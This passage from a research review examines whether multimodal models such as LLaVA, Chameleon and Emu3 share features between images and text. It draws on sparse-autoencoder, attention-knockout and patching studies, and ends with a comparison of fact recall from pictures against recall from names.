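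These figures come from models that use DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on images without captions, so the agreement with text cannot come from the encoder's training. A single matrix was enough to turn the encoder's output into recognisable text features. The models that Krojer and colleagues built with DINOv2 also had mostly interpretable image tokens, but they wrote worse captions, with an average quality score of 4.4 out of 10, against 6.8 for models whose encoders were trained with text.

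Kravets and colleagues edited these features to test whether they affect the output. In each of 100 photographs, they selected the image tokens covering one object. In the first few layers, they either subtracted the text direction for that object from these tokens or added the text direction for a different object. An AI judge then checked the model's new description. A removal succeeded if the description no longer mentioned the object, and a replacement succeeded if it mentioned the new object but not the old one. The judge also checked whether the description contained new details not in the picture. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. I-JEPA is another encoder trained without captions.

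| Connector training | Vision encoder | Removals that worked (of 100) | Without invented details | Replacements that worked (of 100) | Without invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | DINOv2 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary | CLIP | 33 | 13 | 22 | 16 |
| Ordinary | I-JEPA | 26 | 8 | 29 | 20 |
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 96 | 47 | 87 | 59 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 22 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| VISTA | I-JEPA | 33 | 8 | 64 | 17 |

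Replacements are better evidence than removals, because any damage to the tokens that cover a cat might stop the model from mentioning a cat, but only a specific change makes it describe a dog in the same place. With VISTA and DINOv2, directions learned from text had the right effect on image tokens in 87 of 100 cases. In Llama, VISTA raised successful removals from 0 to 82 and replacements from 1 to 93. On a scale from 0 to 2 that rewards accurate descriptions, VISTA scored 1.43 for removal and 1.46 for replacement, compared with 1.06 and 0.99 for the best of the earlier methods that edit features of the vision encoder itself. Removal often had side effects. For example, after the researchers subtracted "cat" from a photo of a cat on a couch, the model described a person sitting there.

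The ordinary connectors are better evidence on whether adapter-based models reuse text features on their own. Adding a text direction to their image tokens rarely worked, and almost never with DINOv2. The edits should have succeeded far more often if these models represented pictured objects with the text directions of their early layers. However, the edits covered only the first three layers of Gemma, where the dictionaries also show little resemblance between images and text. They also used one fixed strength, which may be too weak for image vectors, since these are much longer than text vectors. The result counts against early reuse in ordinary models but leaves open whether the same edits would work at layer 18.

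VISTA did not help with CLIP, probably because CLIP often stores information about an object outside the patches that show it. Kravets and colleagues found that the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay within that object 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 20% of the time for CLIP. With CLIP, a feature for "cat" may be most active at a patch of background, so editing the patches that show the cat leaves much of the model's information about it unchanged.

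Describing images in text features did little harm to scores on standard benchmarks. GQA accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.1% in Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2 and rose from 41.0% to 51.6% in Llama. But these benchmarks require answers in words, so they mostly test what words can express, and a connector could discard much visual detail without lowering its score. Kravets and colleagues note that rare visual concepts may activate only a broader text feature.

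### When the language model also learns from images

In LLaVA and most models like it, the second stage of training changes the language model's weights. This tuning could tie images more closely to existing text features or create new features for images alongside them.

In a work-in-progress post on the Alignment Forum, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied text dictionaries from the original Gemma 2B to a LLaVA model built on it. They used small photographs from 100 categories and listed the most frequently active entries for each category. For dolphins, the top entry at layer 0 was about cooking recipes and server deployment and was active for 30 of 100 photos. The top entry at layer 10 was about underwater animals and marine research and was active for 88. Features from the original language model evidently survive tuning and respond to relevant pictures, again more clearly in deeper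 layers.

Images sometimes activate dictionary entries with unrelated meanings. At layer 12, an entry for cloud computing was active for 89 of 100 photos of clouds. The photos may have activated something close to the word "cloud", including its technical sense. Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the dictionary entries, and it recognised the 100 categories almost as well as the vision encoder's own output allowed. This shows that the text dictionary preserves information about the category, but not that its entries keep their meaning, because a classifier needs only a consistent pattern, such as the cloud computing entry being active for photos of clouds.

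Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, instead trained a dictionary on LLaVA-1.5's activations. Many of the same entries were active when LLaVA defined a word and when it described a picture of what the word names. But the image features came from LLaVA's written description, so the overlap doesn't show whether the image tokens share these entries. They describe the finding as qualitative and preliminary.

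The most extensive evidence on tuned models comes from Palacios and colleagues, who studied seven of them. In one experiment, they made image tokens skip a range of layers, so that the tokens came out unchanged and text tokens could not attend to them within that range. When image tokens skipped the first six layers, average performance stayed above 90% of normal in LLaVA-7B, OneVision-4B and InternVL2-8B, on a scale where 0 is performance without the image. When text tokens skipped only a few early layers, performance on language tasks fell almost to chance. The early layers that assemble words therefore matter little for processing images, which fits the finding that image tokens in the early layers resemble text tokens in the middle layers.

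Skipping five layers at a time did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA, 16 in OneVision and 12 in InternVL2. A second test used attention knockout, which stops text tokens from reading the image tokens but leaves the image tokens' own processing intact. In OneVision, knockout between layers 6 and 12 had almost no effect, although skipping those layers did great damage. The image tokens were therefore exchanging and processing information among themselves before any text token needed it. Neither test identifies the features involved, so OneVision could be using features at this stage that exist only for images.

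Palacios and colleagues next compared images with captions before and after tuning, using information imbalance, where lower values mean closer agreement. In the middle layers of every model, tuning brought the final token of an image prompt much closer to that of the matching caption prompt. Some of the agreement at the final token may come from the question, which is the same in both prompts. A further comparison in LLaVA-7B leaves the question's tokens out. It sets the average activation of the last 173 image tokens against the average activation of the caption's tokens, and combines the imbalance in both directions:

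| Layers (images and text) | Before tuning the language model | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Early (1–5) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Middle (6–17) | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Late (18–32) | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Before tuning, this LLaVA has a trained connector and an unchanged language model, much like the frozen Gemma model. Its image tokens also come to resemble text late in the network. Tuning leaves the late layers almost unchanged and increases agreement in earlier ones. This supports the view that tuning extends an existing correspondence instead of creating one. But neighbourhoods can agree even when the underlying directions differ, so these numbers do not establish that images and text share features.

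After tuning, the modalities still differed at the final token. Text activations predicted the neighbours of image activations better than image activations predicted the neighbours of text activations, particularly in OneVision, so the text version of a scene contained distinctions that the image version lacked. The image tokens may still hold information of their own, since the final token contains only what the model has drawn from them to answer a question.

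If tuning mainly connects images to the abstract features of the middle layers, changing only those layers should be enough. Palacios and colleagues repeated the second training stage with part of the language model frozen each time and tested the results on 20 benchmarks:

| Model | Layers tuned | Performance relative to full tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 6–16 | 98.9% |
| LLaVA-7B | All others | 93.7% |
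| OneVision-4B | 8–25 | 100.4% |
| OneVision-4B | All others | 98.0% |

In LLaVA, tuning 11 middle layers worked better than tuning the other 21. The advantage was generally larger on benchmarks whose questions models cannot answer without seeing the picture. Tuning the middle layers also did less harm to LLaVA's language skills, keeping 99.4% of the fully tuned model's performance on text benchmarks, compared with 91.7% for tuning the other layers.

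These results would be expected if images reuse text features, but they could also occur without reuse. Tuning the outer layers also recovered most of the performance, and the connector was trained in every case. The percentages compare each model with full tuning, not with an untuned language model, so they do not measure how much the middle layers contributed in total. Most importantly, the experiment shows only where tuning is effective, and new weights in the middle layers could just as well build new visual features alongside the text features.

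Llama-3.2-Vision-90B avoids part of this problem because its developers never changed the language model's weights. Image information enters through additional attention layers placed at intervals throughout the network. When Palacios and colleagues kept only the additional layers between layers 10 and 65 active, the model reached 103.5% of its normal performance. With only the remaining additional layers active, it reached 39.5%. So the middle of a language model is the best place to introduce images even when the language model itself has not been trained on them.

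### What text features leave out

The evidence that images reuse text features is strongest for things that captions name, such as dolphins, cats and buildings. Text dictionaries are poorly suited to finding other features, because they have no entries for features that never occur in text. Their contribution appears only as reconstruction error or as scattered, unrelated entries.

*Line of Sight* (2025) addresses this by training dictionaries on a mixture of image and text tokens from LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA, so that features specific to images can have their own entries. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude used a dictionary trained only on text and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responds to pictures of the bridge. A text dictionary can reveal shared features, but it cannot show what proportion of image features are shared. In the joint dictionaries that Liao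 and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-VL, at most a quarter of the entries had the same theme in both modalities, which suggests that the proportion is modest.

There is also direct evidence that moving images towards text makes some visual information harder to recover. In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) connected a frozen DINOv2 to a frozen Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA. Their connector learned to give each image the same sparse features as its caption. When they tried to read out visual information before and after this conversion, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 65.5% on spatial relations and from 66.6% to 59.8% on object recognition. Counting and locating patches also became less accurate. An ordinary connector, without a training objective that matches images to captions, may lose less.

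Although Vicuna's weights came entirely from text, it could use some of the visual detail that the conversion to caption-like features had made less accessible. Shen and colleagues added a second module that corrects the converted image tokens using the original visual features and the user's prompt. The proportion of captions mentioning an object that was not in the picture fell from 13.7% to 9.1%. When the module had no access to the original features, the proportion fell only to 11.4%, so about half of the improvement depended on them.

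## Do models trained on images and text from scratch keep the two apart?

Unlike the models in the connector experiments, which began with a full set of text features that images could come to use, a natively multimodal model starts with no features and has to learn those for images and text at the same time. *The Narrow Gate*, by Serra and colleagues, is the main study comparing the two kinds of model. In Chameleon and Emu3, the two natively multimodal designs they studied, image and text activations stay in separate regions from the first layer to the last. In four models built on pretrained language models, the regions mix in the later layers. However, separate regions do not rule out shared content. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that Chameleon's activations for a picture are closer to those for its own caption than to those for other captions.

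### The gap at each layer

Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, resembles Chameleon. It is a single 32-layer transformer trained from scratch to predict both words and image codes. Its developers released one version that specialises in generating images and another that answers questions about them. Serra and colleagues wanted one model that could do both, so they fine-tuned the image-generating version on 187,500 examples of captions, questions and conversations about pictures. Their Emu3 results therefore come from a model with some extra training in producing text from images.

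The other models were LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Pixtral-12B, Janus and VILA-U. Serra and colleagues ran 10,000 captioned photographs through the models, sometimes with the image first and sometimes with the text first. At each layer, they took the median cosine similarity between image and text activations. They also clustered the activations and computed homogeneity, which is 1 when no cluster contains both image and text activations.

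| Model | Cosine, early layers | Cosine, late layers | Homogeneity, early layers | Homogeneity, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon (7B and 34B) | Below 0.10 | Below 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Emu3 | About 0.2 | About 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | About 0.2 | About 0.5 | Almost 1 | About 0.6 |

Emu3 and LLaVA look much alike in the early layers, but with depth, image and text representations become more similar in LLaVA and less similar in Emu3. Janus, Pixtral and VILA-U follow LLaVA's pattern, with rising similarity and clusters that mix images and text in the late layers. Serra and colleagues attribute the difference between Emu3 and the other models to a combination of training objective, training history and type of image token.

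A large constant difference between images and text is enough to produce both results, as in the invented shared-axis model. The table is therefore good evidence of a wide modality gap in Chameleon and Emu3, but we cannot tell from it whether these models use one direction for dogs in both images and text or a separate direction for each.

### One token carries most of the picture

Chameleon and Emu3 can describe photographs, so information about the image must reach the text despite the gap between their representations. All the models in the study place a special end-of-image token between the picture and the text that follows. This token has the same embedding whatever the picture shows. But because it comes after all the image tokens, attention can add information about them to its activation, and later text tokens can then get that information from a single position.

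To see where the words look, Serra and colleagues added the words "This animal is a" to each of the 10,000 animal photographs from their neighbourhood-overlap test. For each position *j* up to the end-of-image token, they computed the share of attention it received from the text:

*f_j* = (1 / *C*) · average over heads of Σ_i *A_ij*

Here *A_ij* is the attention weight from text token *i* to position *j*, and *C* makes the shares add up to 1. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% of this attention between layers 2 and 6, and at least 15% to 20% in the second half of the network. In Emu3, its share exceeded 30% to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, the share was 10% to 20% up to layer 13 and under 10% in later layers, with the rest spread over the image tokens.

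Attention alone is a poor guide to what a token contributes. In the middle and final layers of Chameleon-7B, the last image token received more attention (between 66% and 86%) than the end-of-image token, but its activations held almost no information about the animal. The last image token scored near 0 in neighbourhood overlap with photos of the same animal. The end-of-image token's score rose above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3 after the first few layers, and stayed high.

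The ordinary image tokens in Chameleon and Emu3 also carried information about the animal in the early layers, but gradually lost it after about layer 10. In LLaVA, the overlap for ordinary image tokens stayed above 0.4 throughout, while the overlap for the end-of-image token fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1. The team found the same pattern when they repeated the test with photographs of everyday scenes, using the neighbours of each photo's caption in a separate text encoder as the reference.

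In the later layers of Chameleon, a typical image token no longer carries much information about which animal the picture shows, at least in a form that determines its nearest neighbours. A low cosine similarity between such a token and a word for the animal is therefore unsurprising, even if the model uses the same directions for images and text. Better places to look for a shared dog feature are the image tokens in early layers and the end-of-image token in later layers.

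### What happens when the text cannot look

The next experiment used attention knockout to stop the text from reading either the end-of-image token or all the image tokens before it. The end-of-image token could still read the whole picture in both conditions. Serra and colleagues tested each model on 2,000 examples per dataset: questions about images (VQAv2), photo captions (MS-COCO and Flickr30k), and the animal photos. The caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people. The animal score is the neighbourhood overlap at the model's output.

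| Model | What the text cannot read | Questions (VQAv2) | Captions (MS-COCO) | Captions (Flickr30k) | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing blocked | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Chameleon-7B | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chameleon-7B | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing blocked | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Emu3 | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
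| Emu3 | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Nothing blocked | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The clearest example is Chameleon-7B, which could hardly caption a picture without the end-of-image token, even though its text tokens could still attend to all 1,024 image tokens. The larger Chameleon's MS-COCO score fell from 0.47 to 0.01 under the same condition. LLaVA captioned almost as well as normal without the end-of-image token but failed almost completely without the image tokens. Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U behaved like LLaVA. Their MS-COCO scores, normally between 0.43 and 0.68, stayed within 0.01 of normal without the end-of-image token and fell to 0.02 or less without the image tokens.

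Serra and colleagues call the end-of-image token a "narrow gate". In Chameleon, it is the main route for image content, though not the only one. When the text had access to only this token, the animal score did not drop, but both caption scores fell by about half. The last image token also seems to matter in the smaller Chameleon model, even though it carries almost no information about the animal's identity. Blocking it alone lowered the MS-COCO score from 0.48 to 0.32 and the Flickr30k score from 0.34 to 0.20. In the larger model, the same block had little effect.

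Emu3 relies less on the end-of-image token. Blocking that token lowered its caption scores by about half, its animal score by 31% and its accuracy on questions by 16%. Questions were an exception in that blocking the image tokens did more harm, lowering accuracy to 0.42 rather than 0.48. This may be because each token in this type of transformer can draw only on earlier tokens, so the end-of-image token is computed without information about the question. It may hold a summary of the scene but lack a detail such as the colour of one person's hat, which the text would then have to get from the image tokens.

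But VQAv2 is also the least reliable of the four tests, because a model can guess many of its answers. With the image tokens blocked, Pixtral and VILA-U still scored 0.37 and 0.39 on it, although their captions showed that they were getting almost no information from the image. Much of Chameleon's score of 0.40 and Emu3's score of 0.42 may therefore come from guessing. LLaVA and Janus scored 0.00, which is worse than guessing, so the block probably also stopped them from answering in the expected form.

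### Swapping the animal

Knockout can show that the models need the end-of-image token, and activation patching can show that the token's content is enough to change the answer. Serra and colleagues paired up 20 kinds of animal, such as alligators with camels. They ran a photo of one animal through the model, saved the end-of-image activation at one layer, and used it to replace the activation at the same layer and token in a run on the other animal. The image tokens in that second run still showed the second animal.

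Replacing an activation from a photo of one animal with one from a photo of a second animal made the second animal's name more likely than the first's in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, at the best layers. The researchers also compared the patched model's next-word probabilities with those for the photo that supplied the activation. The overlap peaked at 0.86 in both sizes of Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3, with a sharp rise about 30% of the way through the network. In LLaVA, the swap had no measurable effect.

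The contrast with LLaVA shows where the models store the animal's identity, but not what kind of feature represents it. LLaVA's image tokens hold this information, so replacing a token that they do not depend on was unlikely to change the answer. Serra and colleagues also copied whole activations between pictures, and none from text, so their experiment could not test whether the picture and the word share a feature. They would share one at the end-of-image token if a camel photo's activation there contained the direction that represents the word "camel", even if the image tokens themselves used different directions.

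### Training the dependence away

A short round of training can remove the dependence on the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples, half of them VQAv2 questions and half conversations about images, while blocking attention from the text tokens to the end-of-image token. Blocking it caused the usual large drop in performance at first, but by the end of training the blocked models did nearly as well on questions and MS-COCO captions as models with nothing blocked. Models trained on the same data without the restriction still depended on the token, so the restriction, not the extra training, removed the dependence.

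These models therefore learned the narrow gate in training, and their architecture does not require it. After a single pass through a small dataset, Chameleon's text tokens could get the necessary information from positions they had previously used less. The researchers tracked performance during this training but not cosines or clusters, so their results don't show whether images and text also moved closer together. The models might have learned to read image-specific features directly, or the image tokens might have come to hold features closer to those of text.

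### Pictures and their own captions

Wu and colleagues tested whether language models represent inputs with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever form the inputs take. They borrowed the term "semantic hub" from a theory in neuroscience, in which one region of the brain combines knowledge from sight, hearing and other senses. Most of their experiments concerned text, such as sentences in English and Chinese, but some used LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B.

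Researchers computed the cosine similarity between 1,000 MS-COCO photographs and their captions at every layer of LLaVA and Chameleon, then subtracted the average similarity between mismatched images and captions. The difference was positive in both models, meaning that images were more similar to their own captions than to unrelated ones. Chameleon's result is more informative because its image codes, unlike LLaVA's vision encoder, were not trained with captions. The transformer itself must have brought the images closer to their captions, although its training objective did not directly reward similarity.

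Random captions differ from the right one in many ways, so this test does not show which content images and text share. Wu and colleagues therefore also looked at individual image patches using the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer to see which words it would predict. When they showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue or black images, the closest word at a patch was the colour's name more than 20% of the time in some of the middle layers.

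At the patches of ordinary photographs, both LLaVA and Chameleon assigned more probability to nouns from the photo's own caption than to nouns from an unrelated caption. A stricter test used labels for the object shown in each part of a photo. LLaVA's patches matched their own labels far better than random ones. In Chameleon, the correct labels matched better than random ones in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

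The weak logit lens result for Chameleon is only limited evidence against shared features at individual patches, because the method may miss them. Chameleon's output layer covers image codes as well as words, and at most image positions the model has learned to predict another image code. A patch could contain a dog feature shared with text even if the model gives the word "dog" very little probability there. Even in adapter-based models, Krojer and colleagues found fitting words for far fewer image tokens with this kind of decoding than by searching for similar text activations.

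### Changing a colour with a word

Wu and colleagues also tested whether Chameleon can use text directions at image positions. They showed it an image with two colours, such as red and green, and chose one colour to change. From some layer onwards, they replaced the activation at every patch of that colour with

*u*_new − *u*_old

where *u*_new is the output-layer vector for the name of a third colour, such as "blue", and *u*_old is the vector for the name of the original colour. They then asked the model which two colours the image contained. The change counted as a success only if the answer included both the new colour and the one they had left alone. Without this condition, a model that simply became more likely to say "blue" whenever anyone asked about colour would have passed.

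At the best layer, more than 80% of the 48 changes succeeded, so later computations in Chameleon can use a direction taken from words when it appears at an image position. This suggests that the model does not process images and text entirely separately. It is the only published test of a text direction inside Chameleon's image tokens that this report describes.

However, this does not show that red patches normally contain the direction for "red". The replacement erased everything the patch held before and kept the new vector the same in all the following layers, so Chameleon may have processed the patches as if they were a row of words in the middle of a picture. Wu and colleagues consider this objection and point out that Chameleon's training included no pictures with words in place of some patches, since it always receives images of one fixed size. That makes the success more surprising,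 but it does not show which directions the model uses for real colours. A more direct test would be to remove the text direction for "red" from a red patch and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

The experiment was also limited to very simple content. Even without any intervention, Chameleon-7B could not reliably recognise colours other than these four, or answer questions about where the colours were. It is unknown whether a word direction for "dog" would work as well on a photograph.

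### Why both findings can be right

Serra and colleagues measured the total similarity of Chameleon's image and text activations, while Wu and colleagues measured how much more similar the activations become when the content matches. This difference may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether Chameleon separates images from text.

Suppose that each activation consists of a constant part, which marks it as image or text, and a part that represents content. Let *s* be the fraction of the squared length that goes to content, and assume that the constant parts are perpendicular to each other and to the content. The cosine similarity of a picture and a caption is then

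cos = *s* · *q*

where *q* is the cosine similarity of the content parts alone. In the shared-axis model, *s* is about 0.08 and *q* is 1 for a dog photo and a dog caption. That model would produce all three findings (a cosine below 0.10, clusters that never mix and higher similarity for matched pairs), although it shares its dog feature completely.

These results would also hold if the model shared very little. If *s* were 0.5 and *q* were 0.16, their product would again be 0.08. Half of each activation would then represent content, but the image and text versions of that content would point in largely different directions. A cosine below 0.10 limits only the product of *s* and *q*, and a positive difference between matched and unmatched pairs shows only that *q* is higher when the content agrees. To separate *s* from *q*, researchers would have to subtract the average image activation and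 the average text activation before computing the cosine, which neither study did. Together, the studies show that images and text have something in common in Chameleon, but they give almost no indication of how much.

The contrast may also arise partly because the two studies measured different positions. Serra and colleagues' cosines cover tokens throughout the picture and the text. Wu and colleagues represent an input by the activation at its last position, which for an image in Chameleon is at or next to the end-of-image token. That token holds the clearest information about what the picture shows. Chameleon may therefore represent a dog in a specifically visual form at the image tokens and convert it into something closer to text at the end of the picture. The weak match between patches and object labels would fit this account. The colour experiment fits it less well, because a text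 direction worked at the patches themselves. But the new colour could have reached the answer through the end-of-image token, which attends to those patches, and Wu and colleagues did not trace the route.

### Dictionaries for Chameleon

Neither study identified individual features in Chameleon. A search found only one sparse autoencoder study of a natively multimodal model, *SAE-V*, by Lou, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained dictionaries for Chameleon-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Anole-7B, the version of Chameleon that can produce images again. For each model, they trained one dictionary on text alone and another on web documents that mix text with images. They tested both on new data that included images. The table gives the average number of dictionary entries active at a time.

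| Model | Dictionary trained on text | Dictionary trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

In Chameleon, the dictionary trained only on text needed almost 25,000 entries to describe an activation of just 4,096 numbers, so it failed to simplify the activation. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the image tokens, which were absent from the dictionary's training data. The dictionary trained on both text and images needed only about 50 entries and reconstructed the activations much better.

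The contrast with Anole suggests that the extreme number is an artifact of that particular dictionary. Anole differs from Chameleon only in the output layer, which comes after the residual stream, so the two models should have the same activations given the same input. A property of Chameleon's features therefore could not explain why one text dictionary used 400 times as many entries as the other.

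A second measure, how well a text dictionary reconstructs image activations, gives more consistent results. In both Chameleon and Anole, the reconstructions were worse than replacing every activation with zeros. LLaVA-NeXT did not have this problem, and a text dictionary from its base language model, Mistral-7B, even worked about as well as one trained on LLaVA-NeXT's own text activations. These results are expected if adapter-based models keep their inherited text features and Chameleon's image tokens lie far from its text tokens. But the constant part of the image activations alone can make a text dictionary fail, as it does in the shared-axis model, so the failure confirms the modality gap but does not show that concepts have separate directions for images and text.

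The dictionaries trained on both modalities could say more about this. Lou and colleagues gave each entry a weight by comparing the text tokens that activate it most with the image tokens that activate it most:

*ω* = (1 / *K*) Σ_i cos(*t_i*, *v_i*)

Here *t_i* and *v_i* are the activations of the *i*-th strongest text token and image token. They scored each training example by adding up the weights of its active entries, and used the scores to choose data for training Chameleon further. Chameleon did 20% better on a test of conversations about images when trained on the best 70% of one dataset than when trained on all of it. With the best 10% of another dataset, it did 25% better.

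Some entries in Chameleon's dictionary respond to both images and text, and they contain information useful for selecting data. They may not stand for the same concept in both modalities, since Liao and colleagues found many mismatched entries in Qwen2.5-VL. Lou and colleagues did not check this for Chameleon or compare how much the two modalities share in Chameleon and in LLaVA-NeXT. Comparing the entries' weights would not be fair, because the weights are raw cosines and Chameleon's wide modality gap would lower them even for a perfectly shared concept.

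### Methods that could settle it

Newer dictionary methods deal with some of these problems, but researchers have so far applied them only to other models. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) divides a dictionary into three parts: one for image tokens, one for text tokens and one shared by both. Each token uses a fixed number of entries from its own part and a fixed number from the shared part. An additional training objective encourages a shared entry to respond to both an image and its accompanying text, and discourages entries from duplicating each other. In the paper's examples, a shared entry responds to pictures and mentions of zebras, while an entry in the text part responds to phrases such as "seems to".

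In Chameleon, the separate parts could absorb whatever marks an activation as image or text, so the common part would not need one entry for dogs in images and another for dogs in text. But the researcher decides in advance how large the common part is and how many of its entries each token uses, so shared entries are expected, and their number does not measure how much the model shares. One would also have to check how well these entries reconstruct the activations and whether changing them has the same effect in both modalities. Lee and colleagues found that, on synthetic data in which the image and text directions for each concept differed, a stronger reward for agreement between the modalities made a dictionary worse at recovering the true directions. Liang and colleagues tested their method on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on InternVL3-8B, all of which have a vision encoder and a connector.

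Comparisons of individual neurons have also concentrated on adapter-based models. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) looks for neurons that are active both when a language model solves text problems and when a vision-language model with the same backbone solves problems with images. It then amplifies these shared neurons to see what they do. The method relies on matching each neuron in one model with its counterpart in the other, so it can't be applied in this form to Chameleon, which was not built from a text-only model. One could still compare how Chameleon's neurons respond to pictures and to words.

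The search found no dictionary or neuron studies of Emu3 or of BAGEL, a newer model that both interprets and generates images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which discusses Chameleon, Emu3 and BAGEL, says it is unclear whether a shared representation makes such models coherent across tasks or whether they merely combine two abilities in one system.

Dictionaries exist for more recent models trained on images. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trained some on Gemma 4 E2B, but only at image tokens and with no text in the prompt, so they cannot show what the two modalities share. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 3, the family in which Wybitul and colleagues found agreement between words and images from the first layer. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of four Qwen3.5 models.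 Qwen's page for the 27-billion-parameter version describes the training as "early fusion training on multimodal tokens", which does not establish that images were present from the start.

The applications in *Qwen-Scope* concern text, such as stopping a model from switching to Chinese in the middle of an English answer. Running images and their captions through the same dictionaries would take little compute and would be a first test of whether a recent model shares features between the two. As with Chameleon, researchers would first have to remove each modality's average activation.

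## Do facts learned from text reach images more easily in natively multimodal models?

A language model that has read about the Perito Moreno Glacier can usually say which country it is in. Given a photograph instead of the name, a multimodal model has to recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. LLaVA-1.5 and its close relatives can often do each step separately but fail when a single question requires both. Even with pictures they can identify, their accuracy is more than a third lower than that of the original language model given the name. Several natively multimodal models lose little or no accuracy, which suggests that joint training lets a model use what it knows from text when it is given an image. But some adapter-based models lose almost as little.

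### Recognising first, recalling second

When a language model processes "Perito Moreno Glacier", the feed-forward networks in its early layers add facts about the glacier to the activations at those tokens. In later layers, attention at the last token of the prompt retrieves the fact needed to answer the question. Every layer has its own weights, and each token passes through it once. If the image tokens don't represent the glacier until layer 20, they have already passed the networks that would have added the fact that it is in Argentina.

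Language models have a similar problem with some questions in text. To name the mother of the inventor of the transistor, a model must first work out who the inventor was. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) suggests that models sometimes do this so late that the remaining layers can't look up the second fact. In a test called back-patching, the researchers copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one, so that it passed through the early layers again. This often produced the right answer.

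Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, found signs that LLaVA recognizes the subject of an image only in its later layers. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the subject of a picture and, at one layer, replaced the image tokens with those from a picture of something else. When they did this at any layer up to about 20 of 32, the model named the subject of the second picture. At later layers it named the original subject, so the subject's identity had already passed from the image tokens to the text tokens. When asked for the spouse or parent of a person in a photograph, models often named the person shown, as if they had identified the person but not gone on to recall the relative.

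Cohen and colleagues suspect that after a model recognizes what an image shows, too few layers remain to recall facts about it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, argue that the remaining layers are the wrong ones, because the facts are stored in earlier layers.

### Fourteen models on pictures they can recognise

Venhoff and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about their subjects, such as who invented the object shown. Each model first had to name the subject. If it got the name wrong, they discarded the question, so that failures of recognition would not count as failures of recall. They tested each model until it had answered 1,000 questions about subjects it recognised.

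The researchers compared each adapter-based model with its original language model, which received the name in text. The natively multimodal models have no text-only original, so the researchers compared each with itself, giving it the name instead of the picture. The relative loss is the difference between the two accuracies divided by the accuracy with the name. The table uses the researchers' labels for the designs.

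| Model | Design | Correct with name (%) | Correct with picture (%) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41 | 23 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Adapter | 41 | 24 | 41.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30 | 19 | 36.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44 | 28 | 36.4 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68 | 56 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36 | 31 | 13.9 |
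| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41 | 36 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30 | 28 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49 | 53 | −8.2 (a gain) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Native | 75 | 71 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77 | 73 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66 | 63 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40 | 40 | 0 |

All five native models lost less than any of the LLaVA models, by a wide margin. The two Qwen2.5-VL models are adapter-based but don't fit this pattern. The smaller one lost 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions, and the larger one did better with pictures than its original language model did with names. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's training on more than 4 trillion tokens of multimodal data. If they are right, enough multimodal training can let an adapter-based model catch up without joint training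 from the start.

The two groups' losses measure slightly different things. LLaVA's visual training changed the weights of its language model, so it may have forgotten some facts altogether, which would increase its measured loss. This kind of forgetting can't add to a native model's loss, because the native model is compared with itself. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how models represent abstract concepts, has the same problem because current frontier models have no text-only counterparts.

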